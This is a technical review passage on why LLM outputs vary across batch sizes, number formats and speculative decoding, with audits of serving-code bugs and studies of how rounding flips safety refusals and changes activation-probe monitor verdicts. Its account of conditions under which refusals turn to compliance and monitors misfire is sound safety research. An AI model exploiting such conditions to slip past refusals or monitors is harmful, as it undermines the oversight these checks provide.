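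The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user can neither see nor control. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is the main reason greedy decoding gives varying replies. When the company multiplied one row of a matrix alone and then together with 2,047 other rows, the results for that row differed. It also multiplied the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times and got identical bits every time, which is evidence against the earlier common explanation that replies vary because parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order.

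Some kernels do vary from run to run. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, sent the same prompt repeatedly to an H100 with no other requests in the batch and still got more than one reply. The variation stopped when they disabled the default attention kernel.

Load can also affect which kernel runs, because serving programs choose kernels and their settings partly by the number of tokens in the batch (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Detent*). The division between prefill and decode also affects rounding. If the program processes 100 tokens in prefill and 50 in decode, attention groups their keys differently than if it had processed all 150 in prefill. A prefix cache can therefore change the rounding even though it stores the right keys and values.

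These small errors pass from layer to layer and shift the logits, which can reverse the order of the top two tokens when they are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The gap in the first run corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125, which is the spacing between adjacent bf16 values from 16 to 32. Qi and colleagues traced one of their changed replies to a logit that moved by this amount, from 24.625 to 24.5, at decoding step 280.

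Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then again on a server handling six requests a second, generating 512 tokens for each. The two replies typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed to the end. After the first difference, though, most replies had almost no further run of matching tokens.

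Much of this variation affects only the wording. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 mathematics problems to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model at three levels of load, using greedy decoding in SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33.

### Why greedy decoding magnifies the error

Suppose the reply to a harmful request can open with either "Sorry", with a logit of 24.625, or "Sure", with a logit of 24.5. If rounding swaps these values, greedy decoding goes from always opening with "Sorry" to always opening with "Sure", a total variation distance of 1 for that token. With sampling at temperature 1, the chance of "Sure" rises only from 46.9% to 53.1%, a distance of 0.06.

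Rounding error has little effect on greedy decoding or sampling when the two tokens' logits are far apart. If the logit for "Sorry" were 5 higher than the logit for "Sure", an error of one bf16 step would not change the greedy choice. Under sampling, it would raise the probability of "Sure" from 0.67% to 0.76%.

Sampled text is not reproducible either, even with a fixed seed. In the first example, the swap would change the opening in about 6% of random draws, and the rest of the reply could then differ. But the probability of each opening would stay close to its original value, and a safety test should estimate that probability.

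A developer who tests refusals once, with greedy decoding on a quiet server, learns only how the model resolved each near-tie in that run. On a busy server, the model may resolve some of them differently. Nothing in this mechanism favours compliance over refusal, so over many prompts there should be changes in both directions. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several replies per prompt and reporting error bars, or using fp32 if time allows only a single greedy run.

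### One thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times using greedy decoding (temperature zero) and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 replies began "Queens, New York" and eight began "New York City". Most of the variety therefore came from later near-ties between tokens, each of which could split a group of replies that had been identical until then.

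The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which give a request bit-identical results whatever other requests are in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were the same. This is good evidence for the batch-size explanation, because the model, the prompt and the decoding rule had not changed.

The figure of 80 comes from one prompt and one model, so it is not a general rate. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar test with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Running one prompt 50 times at varying batch sizes produced three or four distinct outputs, but only one in deterministic mode.

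### Why speculative decoding is exposed even with correct code

When a server is handling a single request, the target model processes one new token per pass in ordinary decoding. With speculative decoding and three draft tokens, it processes four positions at once. Most kernels handle these positions as a batch of four, so they may split their sums differently. The target model's logits can then differ slightly from those it would have computed one token at a time, and the output tokens are chosen using the altered probabilities. vLLM's guide lists batch size among the reasons output can differ with and without speculation.

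In *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (2026), Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets measured the effect with Orthrus, a system in which an added component drafts several tokens and the original model, here Qwen3-1.7B, checks them. They used greedy decoding on 1,190 prompts, with replies of up to 128 tokens, and counted how often Orthrus produced exactly the same tokens as the original model. They tested both the published version of Orthrus and one they trained themselves.

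| Number format | Identical replies, published version | Identical replies, their own version |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 45% | 43% |
| fp16 | 87% | 87% |
| fp32 | 100% | 100% |

Only the number format changed between the rows, so the differences almost certainly came from rounding rather than a mistake in the acceptance rule. In bf16, the published version matched on 88% of English grammar corrections but only 12% of English stories. A story can continue in many plausible ways, so near-ties between possible next words are more common. One grammar correction that didn't match differed only in that "create damage" became "cause damage". Benchmark scores showed no consistent loss.

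Rounding error is more likely to change a longer reply, and using fp32 does not completely prevent this. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems, with replies of up to 32,768 tokens, under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Across these combinations, the length of its greedy replies to the same problem had an average standard deviation of 2,774 tokens in bf16 and 139 in fp32.

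Li and colleagues define lossless text in a way that allows for near-ties. They test a system by feeding its finished text back through the target model. Their standard speculative system departed from the model's top choice at 0.72% of tokens, almost always at a near-tie. Where its text first differed from ordinary greedy decoding, the log-probabilities of the two competing tokens differed by at most 0.232, so one token was at most 26% more likely than the other. Their test rejects a new system if it departs from the top choice too often, or if it has significantly more unexplained departures with large log-probability gaps.

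The same reasoning can help explain a refusal flip. If the original model gives "Sorry" 51% and "Sure" 49%, rounding is a plausible cause. If it gives "Sorry" 95% and "Sure" 5%, the gap in log-probability is 2.9, more than ten times the largest gap that Li and colleagues saw. An engineer who finds "Sure" in the greedy output in that case should look for a fault in the code.

### How to make replies reproducible

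A batch-invariant kernel adds the terms for each request in an order that does not depend on the rest of the batch. For matrix multiplication, the simplest way to do this is to use one configuration for every batch size. Attention needs more care because its sums grow with the text. A kernel that chooses the number of groups according to the load would divide the same 1,000 keys differently at different times. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of each group instead. With a size of 256, 1,000 keys always form three groups of 256 and one of 232.

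Batch-invariant kernels are slower, because a fixed configuration cannot use every core when the batch is small. They also have to cover every operation in the model. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by monishver11, describes a vLLM test that compared greedy output with and without speculative decoding, with batch-invariant mode turned on. On Nvidia L4 GPUs the outputs sometimes diverged, once at token 32 and once at token 81. Two operations were not using the batch-invariant kernels: the final layer that produces the logits, and a normalisation step for which a compiler had generated its own kernel. The test passed consistently once both were fixed. On A100 GPUs it had passed 20 times out of 20 even before the fixes, so a pass on one type of chip is weak evidence about another.

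vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the mode as a beta feature. Its developers' task list, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, puts support for speculative decoding under "nice to have" and notes that it might be hard.

Other remedies keep the fast kernels and control how the program uses them. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape so the kernels add in the same order each time. Qi and colleagues also fix the shape, but they process several prompts together and keep the protected request in the same position. Their guarantee holds only for a fixed batch size. Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and the variation comes from the program's choice among them. Their system, Detent, finds the few settings that let the batch affect that choice and locks them before the server starts.

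Gond and colleagues adapt speculative decoding in a system called LLM-42. It first generates tokens in the ordinary way, in whatever batch the server has. The same model then checks a fixed number of these tokens in a pass that always has the same shape. LLM-42 keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the checking pass's token at that point and discards the rest. It also replaces the cached keys and values with those from the checking pass so that earlier rounding errors can't affect later tokens. Only requests that need reproducible output are checked, and in one test more than half of these requests had no tokens discarded.

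The costs below are relative to the same serving program in its standard mode.

| Remedy | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Original batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | 55 seconds for 1,000 short replies instead of 26, later reduced to 42 (Thinking Machines Lab) |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% slower on average with its two faster attention kernels (LMSYS); 24% to 36% lower throughput (Gond and colleagues) |
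| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | More than twice the latency in batches of four (Qi and colleagues) |
| Fixed batch shape (BlockLock) | 5.4% to 6.9% more latency in vLLM, in batches of four (Qi and colleagues) |
| Checking and rolling back (LLM-42) | 3% more median latency when 2% of requests need reproducible output (Gond and colleagues) |
| Fixed kernel selection (Detent) | 4% to 17% more latency per token on four GPUs (Xin and colleagues) |

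These figures come from different models, chips and workloads, and mostly from the designers of the remedies. On four GPUs, Xin and colleagues measured latencies of 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard for the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang, though the highest figures come from overloaded servers. They also ported LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang. LLM-42's median latency was 15% to 20% above Detent's when 2% of requests needed reproducible output, and four to five times Detent's when all of them did. But Detent has to be tuned for the expected traffic. One workload of long documents took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for chat as with settings tuned for that workload.

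The built-in modes also slow down users who don't need them. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang generated 931 tokens a second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 needed reproducible output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to 415, compared with 911 for LLM-42.

Batch-invariant kernels make output reproducible, but not necessarily safer. They still round, but they do so consistently, so when two tokens have nearly equal scores, the model picks the same one every time. If it happens to comply with a harmful request, it will comply whenever that request arrives. This consistency helps testers, who will see the same failure if they use the same set-up as the public service.

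That set-up includes the number of GPUs. When a model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs each compute part of a sum and then add their parts together, so using four GPUs instead of two changes how the numbers are grouped. LMSYS reported in 2025 that SGLang's mode was deterministic on one or two GPUs but needed further work for more. Detent and vLLM's mode now fix the order in which the GPUs combine their parts, but Xin and colleagues guarantee identical output only within one deployment. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removes the dependence on the number of GPUs by arranging every sum as a fixed binary tree. The same pairs of partial results are added whether they are on one GPU or on different ones, so the result has the same bits for any supported number of GPUs.

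## Audits of speculative decoding code

When a model writes different text with speculative decoding than without it, the cause may be rounding or a bug. A bug can be far more serious because it can violate the assumptions of the exactness proof and move the output far from the target model's distribution. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (Zhang, Dey and colleagues, 2025) compared several implementations with ordinary decoding and found that two methods from earlier papers produced gibberish, though their speed was competitive.

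One prompt in the audit was "The weather today is". The target model alone continued with "not as bad as it was yesterday". BSP, a method from 2023, repeated the word "not". The output of DSD, a method from 2025, began with the symbol for an unknown token. The original papers reported real speeds for both methods, but the text produced at those speeds was useless.

### How a batch falls out of step

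Many GPU programs store a batch as a rectangular table with one row per sequence. They pad shorter sequences on the left with filler tokens and use a mask to exclude the filler from attention. Ordinary decoding adds one token to every row per pass, so the table stays rectangular. But in speculative decoding the target model may accept three draft tokens in one row and none in another, which leaves the rows uneven and creates what engineers call the ragged tensor problem.

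Zhang, Dey and colleagues state two invariants, conditions that must hold after every round. The alignment invariant is that all rows have the same total length L:

padᵢ + lenᵢ = L for every sequence i,

where padᵢ is the amount of padding in row i and lenᵢ the number of real tokens. The correspondence invariant concerns position numbers and the cache. A real token in column j must have the position number

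posᵢ(j) = (number of real tokens in columns 0 to j of row i) − 1,

so that the first real token is always number 0. The cache entry for that position must also be the one that the target model computed for that token.

Suppose sequence A has six tokens, sequence B has four, and the draft model proposes three more for each. The target model accepts all three for A and adds one of its own. It rejects the first token proposed for B and replaces it with its own, so B gains only one token.

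| Sequence | Before the round (padding + tokens) | Tokens gained | After the round (padding + tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 + 6 = 6 | 4 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| B | 2 + 4 = 6 | 1 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

To restore alignment, the program changes each row's padding by the table's growth minus the number of tokens that row gained. For B this is (10 − 6) − 1 = 3, so its padding rises from two to five. B's cached keys and values must also move three columns to the right.

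B's correction is now in column 9, but it is B's fifth token, so its position number should be 4. If the program used the column number, attention would treat B's earlier tokens as five places further away than they are. The program also has to delete the keys and values that the checking pass computed for B's three discarded drafts. Otherwise, the model continues as if those drafts were part of its reply.

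BSP uses masks to hide rejected tokens but leaves the cache misaligned. Other designs avoid this fault but discard usable tokens or need more memory. A program can limit every row to the number of new tokens gained by the row that gained the fewest, which in the example would discard three of A's four new tokens. An older version of vLLM made several copies of each sequence, each with a longer run of draft tokens than the last, which multiplied memory use.

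Zhang, Dey and colleagues wrote a corrected version, EQSPEC, that removes the padding, adds the new tokens, pads the rows again and moves the cache entries to match. They prove that this preserves alignment. Because the program moves the cached vectors without recomputing them, this step adds no rounding error, but it took up to 38% of the total time in their measurements. A second version, EXSPEC, saves much of that time by batching sequences that already have the same length.

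Current versions of vLLM and SGLang pack sequences end to end in a flat buffer, so they don't need rows of equal length. They must still use correct position numbers and remove rejected draft tokens from the cache.

### What the comparison found

Zhang, Dey and colleagues used three pairs of target and draft models, with targets of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They ran prompts from SpecBench, a standard test set for speculative decoding, with greedy decoding and five draft tokens per round. They compared the output with text that the target model generated without speculation, one prompt at a time.

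Exact match is the share of replies identical to the reference, and partial match is the share of tokens before the first difference. The table gives both for batches of four.

| Method | Vicuna-7B (exact / partial) | Qwen3-8B (exact / partial) | GLM-4-9B (exact / partial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary batching, no speculation | 53.8% / 98.2% | 92.9% / 96.5% | 93.3% / 97.2% |
| EQSPEC | 92.1% / 98.6% | 92.3% / 95.7% | 96.5% / 98.3% |
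| EXSPEC | 90.8% / 97.6% | 95.0% / 97.1% | 95.2% / 97.7% |
| BSP | 0.2% / 31.3% | 2.1% / 12.6% | 0.6% / 8.1% |
| DSD | 0.0% / 2.2% | 0.0% / 0.6% | 0.0% / 0.8% |

At batch sizes of one and four, the corrected versions matched the reference on 90.8% to 97.3% of replies. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which supports speculative decoding only for single sequences, matched it on 94.6% to 97.1%.

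The ragged tensor problem explains only part of the failures. It can't occur in a batch of one, but BSP matched on at most 3.5% of replies at that size and DSD on at most 0.2%. Both programs also contain simpler mistakes. BSP keeps rejected drafts in the cache, and DSD takes the token that ends each round from the draft model, although the exact rule requires the target model. Batching made the results worse, for instance lowering BSP's partial match on Vicuna from 39.7% to 31.3%.

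DSD's mistake would matter for safety even if the output were fluent. The draft model would write some tokens without a check, so at those positions the output would follow q instead of p. If the refuse/comply choice from the earlier example fell at such a position, the compliance rate would be the draft model's 50% instead of the target model's 8%.

### Telling a code fault from rounding

Exact match and partial match together help to locate a fault. Wrong position numbers tend to corrupt the text almost immediately, so both scores are near zero, as with DSD. When errors build up in the cache, replies start correctly and then drift into repetition, so exact match is low but partial match is higher, as with BSP. Rounding leaves most replies identical to the reference, and the others usually share a long opening with it before rounding changes the choice between two nearly tied tokens. The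 corrected versions fit this last pattern, with partial matches of 95.7% to 98.6%.

The mismatches from ordinary batching on Vicuna are harder to explain. Almost half the replies differed from the reference, but a partial match of 98.2% means they differed only after about 96% of their tokens on average. It is not obvious why rounding would change replies only so late. The batched program may have handled the ends of replies differently.

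The pattern alone can't rule out a rare fault, since one that affected one reply in twenty could give the same scores as rounding. A stronger test removes the rounding differences and checks for any remaining mismatch. Zhang, Dey and colleagues did this in vLLM with 80 prompts, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and three draft tokens per round. The table counts replies identical to those from ordinary decoding of one request at a time.

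| GPU | Batch-invariant mode | Batched, no speculation | Speculation, one request at a time | Speculation, batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | On | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| H100 | Off | 66 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 62 of 80 |
| A100 | On | 62 of 80 | 58 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| A100 | Off | 58 of 80 | 61 of 80 | 63 of 80 |

On the H100, batching changed 14 replies even without speculation. Turning on the batch-invariant kernels removed every mismatch, including those under speculation. This is good evidence that vLLM's code met the proof's conditions in that set-up, although a fault affecting 1% of replies would have a 45% chance of going undetected in a test of 80 prompts. On the A100, the kernels made little difference even without speculation, which suggests that they did not provide batch invariance on that chip.

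Evidence from other set-ups is less reassuring. An older version of vLLM produced the same replies with and without speculation 96.9% of the time on Vicuna, but only 65.6% of the time on Qwen3-8B. SGLang, using the EAGLE drafting method, matched on 69.8% and 47.7% of replies respectively, and its deterministic mode raised these figures to 85.0% and 50.6%. Zhang, Dey and colleagues conclude from the Vicuna result that most of the differences came from rounding. However, deterministic mode removed only about half of the mismatches on Vicuna and hardly any on Qwen3, so the cause of the Qwen3 mismatches is still unknown.

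### What vLLM promises and what the tests require

vLLM's developers claim only that speculative decoding is lossless up to hardware precision, and they do not guarantee stable log-probabilities. To show that the code is correct, they rely on their own tests of the acceptance routine and of whether greedy decoding gives the same output with and without speculation.

vLLM's test suite covers speculative decoding among many other features. The suite has 37 groups and 266 jobs, according to *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (vLLM, 2026). For each proposed code change, the system schedules only the groups it identifies as relevant.

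The greedy "equality" tests allow some outputs to differ. For EAGLE, one vLLM test originally required identical text for at least 66% of prompts. NickLucche lowered this to 60% in *Fix flaky test_eagle_correctness test* because the test sometimes failed. The test could therefore miss a fault that changed a third of all replies, though it would catch failures as severe as those of BSP and DSD.

NVIDIA's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, has a similar test. hchings (2025) changed it to require a similarity score of at least 0.8, based on matching runs of characters, instead of identical text. "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" score 0.95 on this measure. Rounding would make a strict test fail at random, but the looser tests can't detect a small number of changed refusals. Batch-invariant kernels would make a strict test possible again on hardware that supports them.

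### Faults in widely used programs

Some services run prefill and decode on separate servers and send the cached keys and values between them. In *Wrong Answer in PD disaggregation*, Ch3ngY1 (2026) reported that SGLang could give wrong answers if only the decode server used speculative decoding. The decode server had extra cache layers for its draft model. The transfer code did not account for these layers when it calculated where to write the value vectors, so the value cache ended up empty.

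On 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test, a GLM-4.5 Air model scored 1.1% with the fault and 91.6% after the repair. Output speed alone would not have revealed the fault, since it was almost the same before and after the repair, at 2,249 and 2,246 tokens a second. But the test took 295 seconds with the fault instead of 63, because the replies were nearly five times as long on average.

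A fault in vLLM had a subtler effect. In March 2026, a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored 74% on GSM8K in an automatic test with a target of 93% and a minimum of 85%. SandishKumarHN (2026) at first thought the score was only just too low and proposed relaxing the target in *Lower Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-BF16 GSM8K accuracy threshold to 0.91*. A reviewer pointed out the true score and asked for a proper fix. SandishKumarHN then attributed the low score to an indexing error. vLLM counted placeholders for future drafts as part of the text, looked up a token in an empty slot and passed the invalid value −1 to the draft model.

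This explanation is probably incomplete. The exactness proof holds for any draft model, so bad drafts should slow the system down without making its answers worse. A fall of 19 percentage points means the error also reached the target model's computation or the acceptance step, or there was another fault. The proof helps with debugging because it separates faults that can only slow the system down from those that can change its output.

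In April 2025, a vLLM maintainer reported that, at temperatures above zero, the program drew draft tokens at random but ignored their probabilities in the acceptance test (vLLM, 2025). As a stopgap, the developers made the draft model always propose its most probable token. A year later, bedeks (2026), in *Wire draft_probs into probabilistic draft_model rejection*, found that the probabilities still did not reach the acceptance routine in one configuration. Supplying them raised the acceptance rate from 22% to 45%.

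Whether the omission changes the output depends on what the routine does without the probabilities. If it treats every drafted token as certain, with q(x) = 1, it accepts x with probability p(x) and, after a rejection, draws from p with x removed. The one-token proof applies to whichever token the draft model proposes, so the output still follows p. In the refuse/comply example, the acceptance rate falls from 50% to 40%, but the model still refuses 90% of the time. A routine that combined this acceptance test with a different correction could change the distribution. tomasruizt, who contributed vLLM's newer support for draft models, wrote in *Up to 3.55x Faster* that this support did not yet offer lossless sampling above temperature zero, and benchmarked it with greedy decoding.

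Other faults are obvious. According to *CVE-2026-54234 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), vLLM's acceptance routine could produce a correction token just outside the vocabulary. vLLM then converted the token to −1 and passed it to the draft model, and the server crashed for every user. A remote user could trigger the crash deliberately. Version 0.24.0 fixed the fault.

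Release notes list more fixes but rarely specify how much text the faults affected. vLLM's notes list several correctness problems in a scheduling feature, especially when it is combined with multi-token prediction, a form of drafting. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* mention numerical instability in attention kernels during speculative decoding.

### What matching text says about refusals

None of these audits and tests measured refusals. If all the text is identical to the reference, the refusals on those prompts are identical too. But if 5% of replies to harmful prompts differ, the share of all replies to those prompts that changed from refusals to answers could be anything from zero to 5%.

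Corrupted text can also mislead a safety test. A keyword judge that looks for phrases such as "I can't" would label an endless repetition of "not" as compliance, even though it provides no harmful help. A mild cache fault that left the text fluent would be more worrying. If the target model rejected a draft such as "Sure, here is how", leftover cache entries could still push the rest of the reply towards compliance. BSP also leaves rejected entries in the cache, but its output was too corrupted to show whether they have this effect.

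Greedy comparisons also miss errors that appear only in sampling. One such error is to always draft the most probable token but test it as if it had been drawn at random, which doubled compliance in the refuse/comply example. Under greedy decoding, a program with this error correctly refuses every time in that example and passes every test of greedy equality. Testing the acceptance routine alone would also miss the error, because the routine works correctly when given the right inputs. A developer would have to sample many replies from the complete system, with and without speculation, and compare the refusal rates to find it.

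## Experiments on batch size and number format: refusals and safety monitors

Changing the batch size or the number format affects only how the chip rounds its calculations, not the model's function. Kadadekar measured how often this changes refusals, and Khatri measured how often it changes the verdicts of activation probes. After human review, Kadadekar's main test implied that refusals changed on fewer than two prompts in a thousand. Khatri's probes almost always gave the same verdict when the text was the same, but the text often changed.

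### An early excess of safety changes

Kadadekar's batching study, from May 2026, uses greedy decoding throughout, so any change in a reply comes from the serving conditions, not random sampling. Three of its six test sets cover safety, with harmful requests, jailbreaks, and questions designed to reveal social bias. The other three test knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, and act as controls. If batching disturbed all text equally, labels should change about as often on the controls as on the safety prompts.

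Kadadekar began by scoring 31,410 replies from three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, at batch sizes from 1 to 32. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. A smaller repeat, on a subset of prompts where changes were more common, gave 1.68% and 0.42%. Refusals therefore seemed three to four times as likely to change as ordinary answers.

In most of these runs, Kadadekar sent the requests simultaneously and let the server batch them. To check that this had worked, Kadadekar also submitted lists of prompts as explicit batches. This changed 0.80% of safety labels, and the results agreed with those from simultaneous sending 99.4% of the time, so the changes were not just an artifact of how the requests arrived.

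Many of these changes were scoring errors, however. A keyword rule that looks for "can't" with a straight apostrophe can miss the same word with a curly one. After Kadadekar standardised the characters, 26 changes towards unsafe and 18 towards safe remained. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The human reviewer then confirmed only 17 of 63 candidate flips, which implies a corrected rate of about 0.16%.

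Scoring errors probably explain much of the original excess too. An automatic scorer has more chances to make mistakes on the safety prompts, because a model can word a refusal in dozens of ways but usually answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter. The corrected 0.16% is close to the 0.14% for capability labels, although the two are only roughly comparable because the capability figure still comes from automatic scoring.

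The corrected rate is uncertain in other ways. Only one person reviewed the candidates, so there is no measure of how often a second reviewer would have disagreed. The review also couldn't add missed flips, only remove false ones. If a reply began with "I can't" and then gave the harmful instructions, the scorer might have labelled it a refusal, in which case the reviewer would never have seen it.

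### Fifteen models, and the opposite direction

Kadadekar next compared batch sizes on 15 models, using 127,224 scored replies. The excess of safety changes disappeared, with safety labels changing 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The rate of safety changes ranged from 0.00% to 2.39% across models, so the average is a poor predictor of any one model's rate.

The type of safety training did not explain these differences. Kadadekar sorted the models into four categories of training, and their average rates of safety changes differed by at most 0.28 percentage points, though 15 models are too few to rule out a modest effect. How often batching changed a model's text at all was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.91 with the rate of safety changes. Some correlation is inevitable, because a refusal can't become an answer unless the text changes. The correlation is still useful,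 because a developer can count changed texts without a judge and then examine the refusals of unstable models more closely.

Most of the flips in this larger test made the models more cautious, with 159 from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. Unless the 240 flips were not independent, such an imbalance would almost never occur by chance if rounding favoured neither direction. They may not be independent, because the same prompt can be counted several times. A model that is nearly tied between complying and refusing may comply when the prompt runs alone, then refuse at several of the five larger batch sizes, and each refusal counts as a separate flip in the same direction. A few such prompts could skew the total. These labels also came from automatic scoring, so some of the flips are probably not real.

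### Whether other users' requests matter

If batching affects replies only through rounding, the size and shape of a batch can change a reply, but the words in other users' requests should not. Kadadekar tested this with five mixes of requests in batches of eight, collecting 14,250 scored replies from vLLM.

The mix had no detectable effect on the overall rate of unsafe replies. But the test could reliably detect only a difference of at least 4.7 percentage points, almost 30 times the corrected flip rate of 0.16%. Kadadekar could also confirm shared batches in only 22.1% of cases. If the remaining requests ran separately, they would have diluted any true effect to about a fifth of its size.

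Of the 31 flips, 28 (90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 75% to 97%) were in the unsafe direction, the reverse of the pattern across the 15 models. The flips come from three mixes, with about ten in each, so if the same prompts flipped under every mix, there are only about ten independent cases. Kadadekar does not consider this enough evidence for routing requests according to what else is in the batch. The result would be a good reason to repeat the test with more prompts and proper confirmation that the requests ran together.

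### Removing the changes with batch-invariant kernels

To test the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the three-model test, using vLLM on an H100. With the standard kernels, the text changed on 25 prompts and the label on 22. With batch-invariant kernels, neither changed on any prompt. The unchanged text is good evidence that rounding in the standard kernels had caused the changes on these prompts, and it is stronger evidence than the unchanged labels because it doesn't depend on a judge.

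Kadadekar chose 55 prompts that had already flipped once, so the 22 that flipped again do not provide an estimate of how often refusals flip. The 33 that did not flip again may be more informative. Of the 22 that did, only 15 flipped in the original direction, which is not clearly more than the 11 expected by chance. Near-ties would produce this pattern, since a different chip or software version may resolve each one differently.

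The retest covered one version of vLLM, one type of chip and three small models. Kadadekar did not test very large models, models that run across several GPUs, or replies sampled at higher temperatures. The models ran in fp16, so refusals may flip more often on the many servers that use the coarser bf16.

### Why another study found much higher rates

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt five times with greedy decoding. Depending on the model, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts received more than one label. That is at least 30 times Kadadekar's corrected rate.

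Much of the gap comes from what each researcher counted. Larsen used the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to label each reply as refusal, partial help or compliance, so a move from a flat refusal to a hedged reply counted as a change. A prompt also counted as changed if any of its five labels differed, which is more likely than a difference between two runs. The prompts included 112 requests about copyrighted material, such as song lyrics or passages from books. When Larsen pooled greedy and sampled runs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, these requests were far less stable than any other kind.

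The judge sometimes gave different labels to identical responses. Qwen 2.5 produced exactly the same text in all five runs on 154 prompts, yet the judge's labels varied on nine of them. If the judge was equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, its inconsistency would account for about 51 of the 81 changes that Larsen recorded for this model. For the Llama model, the labels varied on only one of the 643 prompts where the responses were identical, so most of the changes there reflect real differences in wording. It is less clear whether those differences would matter to someone seeking harmful help.

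Despite these changes, a single greedy run of the Llama model matched the majority label from five runs on 98.7% of prompts. At temperature 1, the match rate was 90.3%. One greedy run therefore shows fairly reliably what greedy decoding usually does.

### How activation probes respond

In September 2026, Khatri tested whether probes still work when the batch size or number format differs from the one used to train them. The study used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, and the formats fp32, fp16 and bf16. The 768 probes ranged from simple linear classifiers to small neural networks. Some took a model's activations at the last token of the prompt as input, and others took those at the 5th, 10th or 20th generated token.

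Khatri had trained another 96 probes but discarded them because Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number fp16 can hold, and turned into invalid values. A probe is useless in that set-up, but an operator can easily detect the problem by checking for invalid values.

Khatri measured stability by applying the same probe to the same example in two runs that differed in batch size, number format or both. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed, separately for examples whose generated tokens matched at every recorded position and for the rest.

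| Token the probe reads | All examples | Same generated tokens | Different generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

When probes read the prompt, which was identical in both runs, only 0.076% of verdicts changed. At the 20th generated token, the text differed in 21% of comparisons, and these accounted for about 96% of the changed verdicts. Rounding mostly changed verdicts by changing the text that the probes read, and rarely changed them directly.

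In bf16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs and the 20th token for 25%. In fp16, it altered the first token for 0.4% of inputs and the 20th for 3.6%. In fp32, it altered no recorded tokens and none of the 201,960 probe verdicts.

Changing the batch size in bf16 altered a probe's verdict on the prompt in 0.14% of cases, and was about 15 times as likely to alter the model's first token. Khatri's explanation is that a probe chooses between two classes that are usually well separated, whereas the model chooses from more than 100,000 tokens, and the top candidates are often nearly tied.

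Batch size deserves as much attention as number format when a developer checks a probe. In Gemma, changing the batch size in bf16 moved the activations by about 0.49%, slightly more than the 0.44% caused by converting the model from fp32 to bf16. Gemma was the only model for which Khatri could compare the two effects on the same type of GPU.

Verdicts changed about equally often in each direction, with 6,671 going one way and 6,813 the other at token 20. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the share of true cases the probes caught changed by at most 0.34 percentage points. So the probes performed about as well overall, but gave different answers on some individual examples.

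### From spam filters to safety monitors

Khatri's probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or genuine, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety monitors, which look for deception or misuse. Khatri expects such monitors to be more sensitive to these changes. They have to make harder distinctions with very few false alarms, so more examples may lie close to the threshold. Production servers also use larger and more varied batches than this study did.

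A changed verdict would also mean something different for a monitor that reads replies. A film review's sentiment doesn't depend on what the model writes after it, so when a probe gives two verdicts on one review, at least one is wrong. But if the model refuses in one run and gives harmful instructions in the other, the monitor should change its verdict. Khatri's 12.9% therefore can't be used to estimate such a monitor's error rate.

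For monitors that read generated text, Khatri suggests batch-invariant decoding. Another suggestion is to run the finished text through the model again in a fixed set-up and apply the probe there. This would make the verdict on a given text repeatable, which is valuable for an audit. But the text would still vary between runs, and that variation caused nearly all the changed verdicts. Developers can also measure how often their own monitor's verdicts change across the batch sizes and formats they use.

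### Whether deterministic testing hides rare harms

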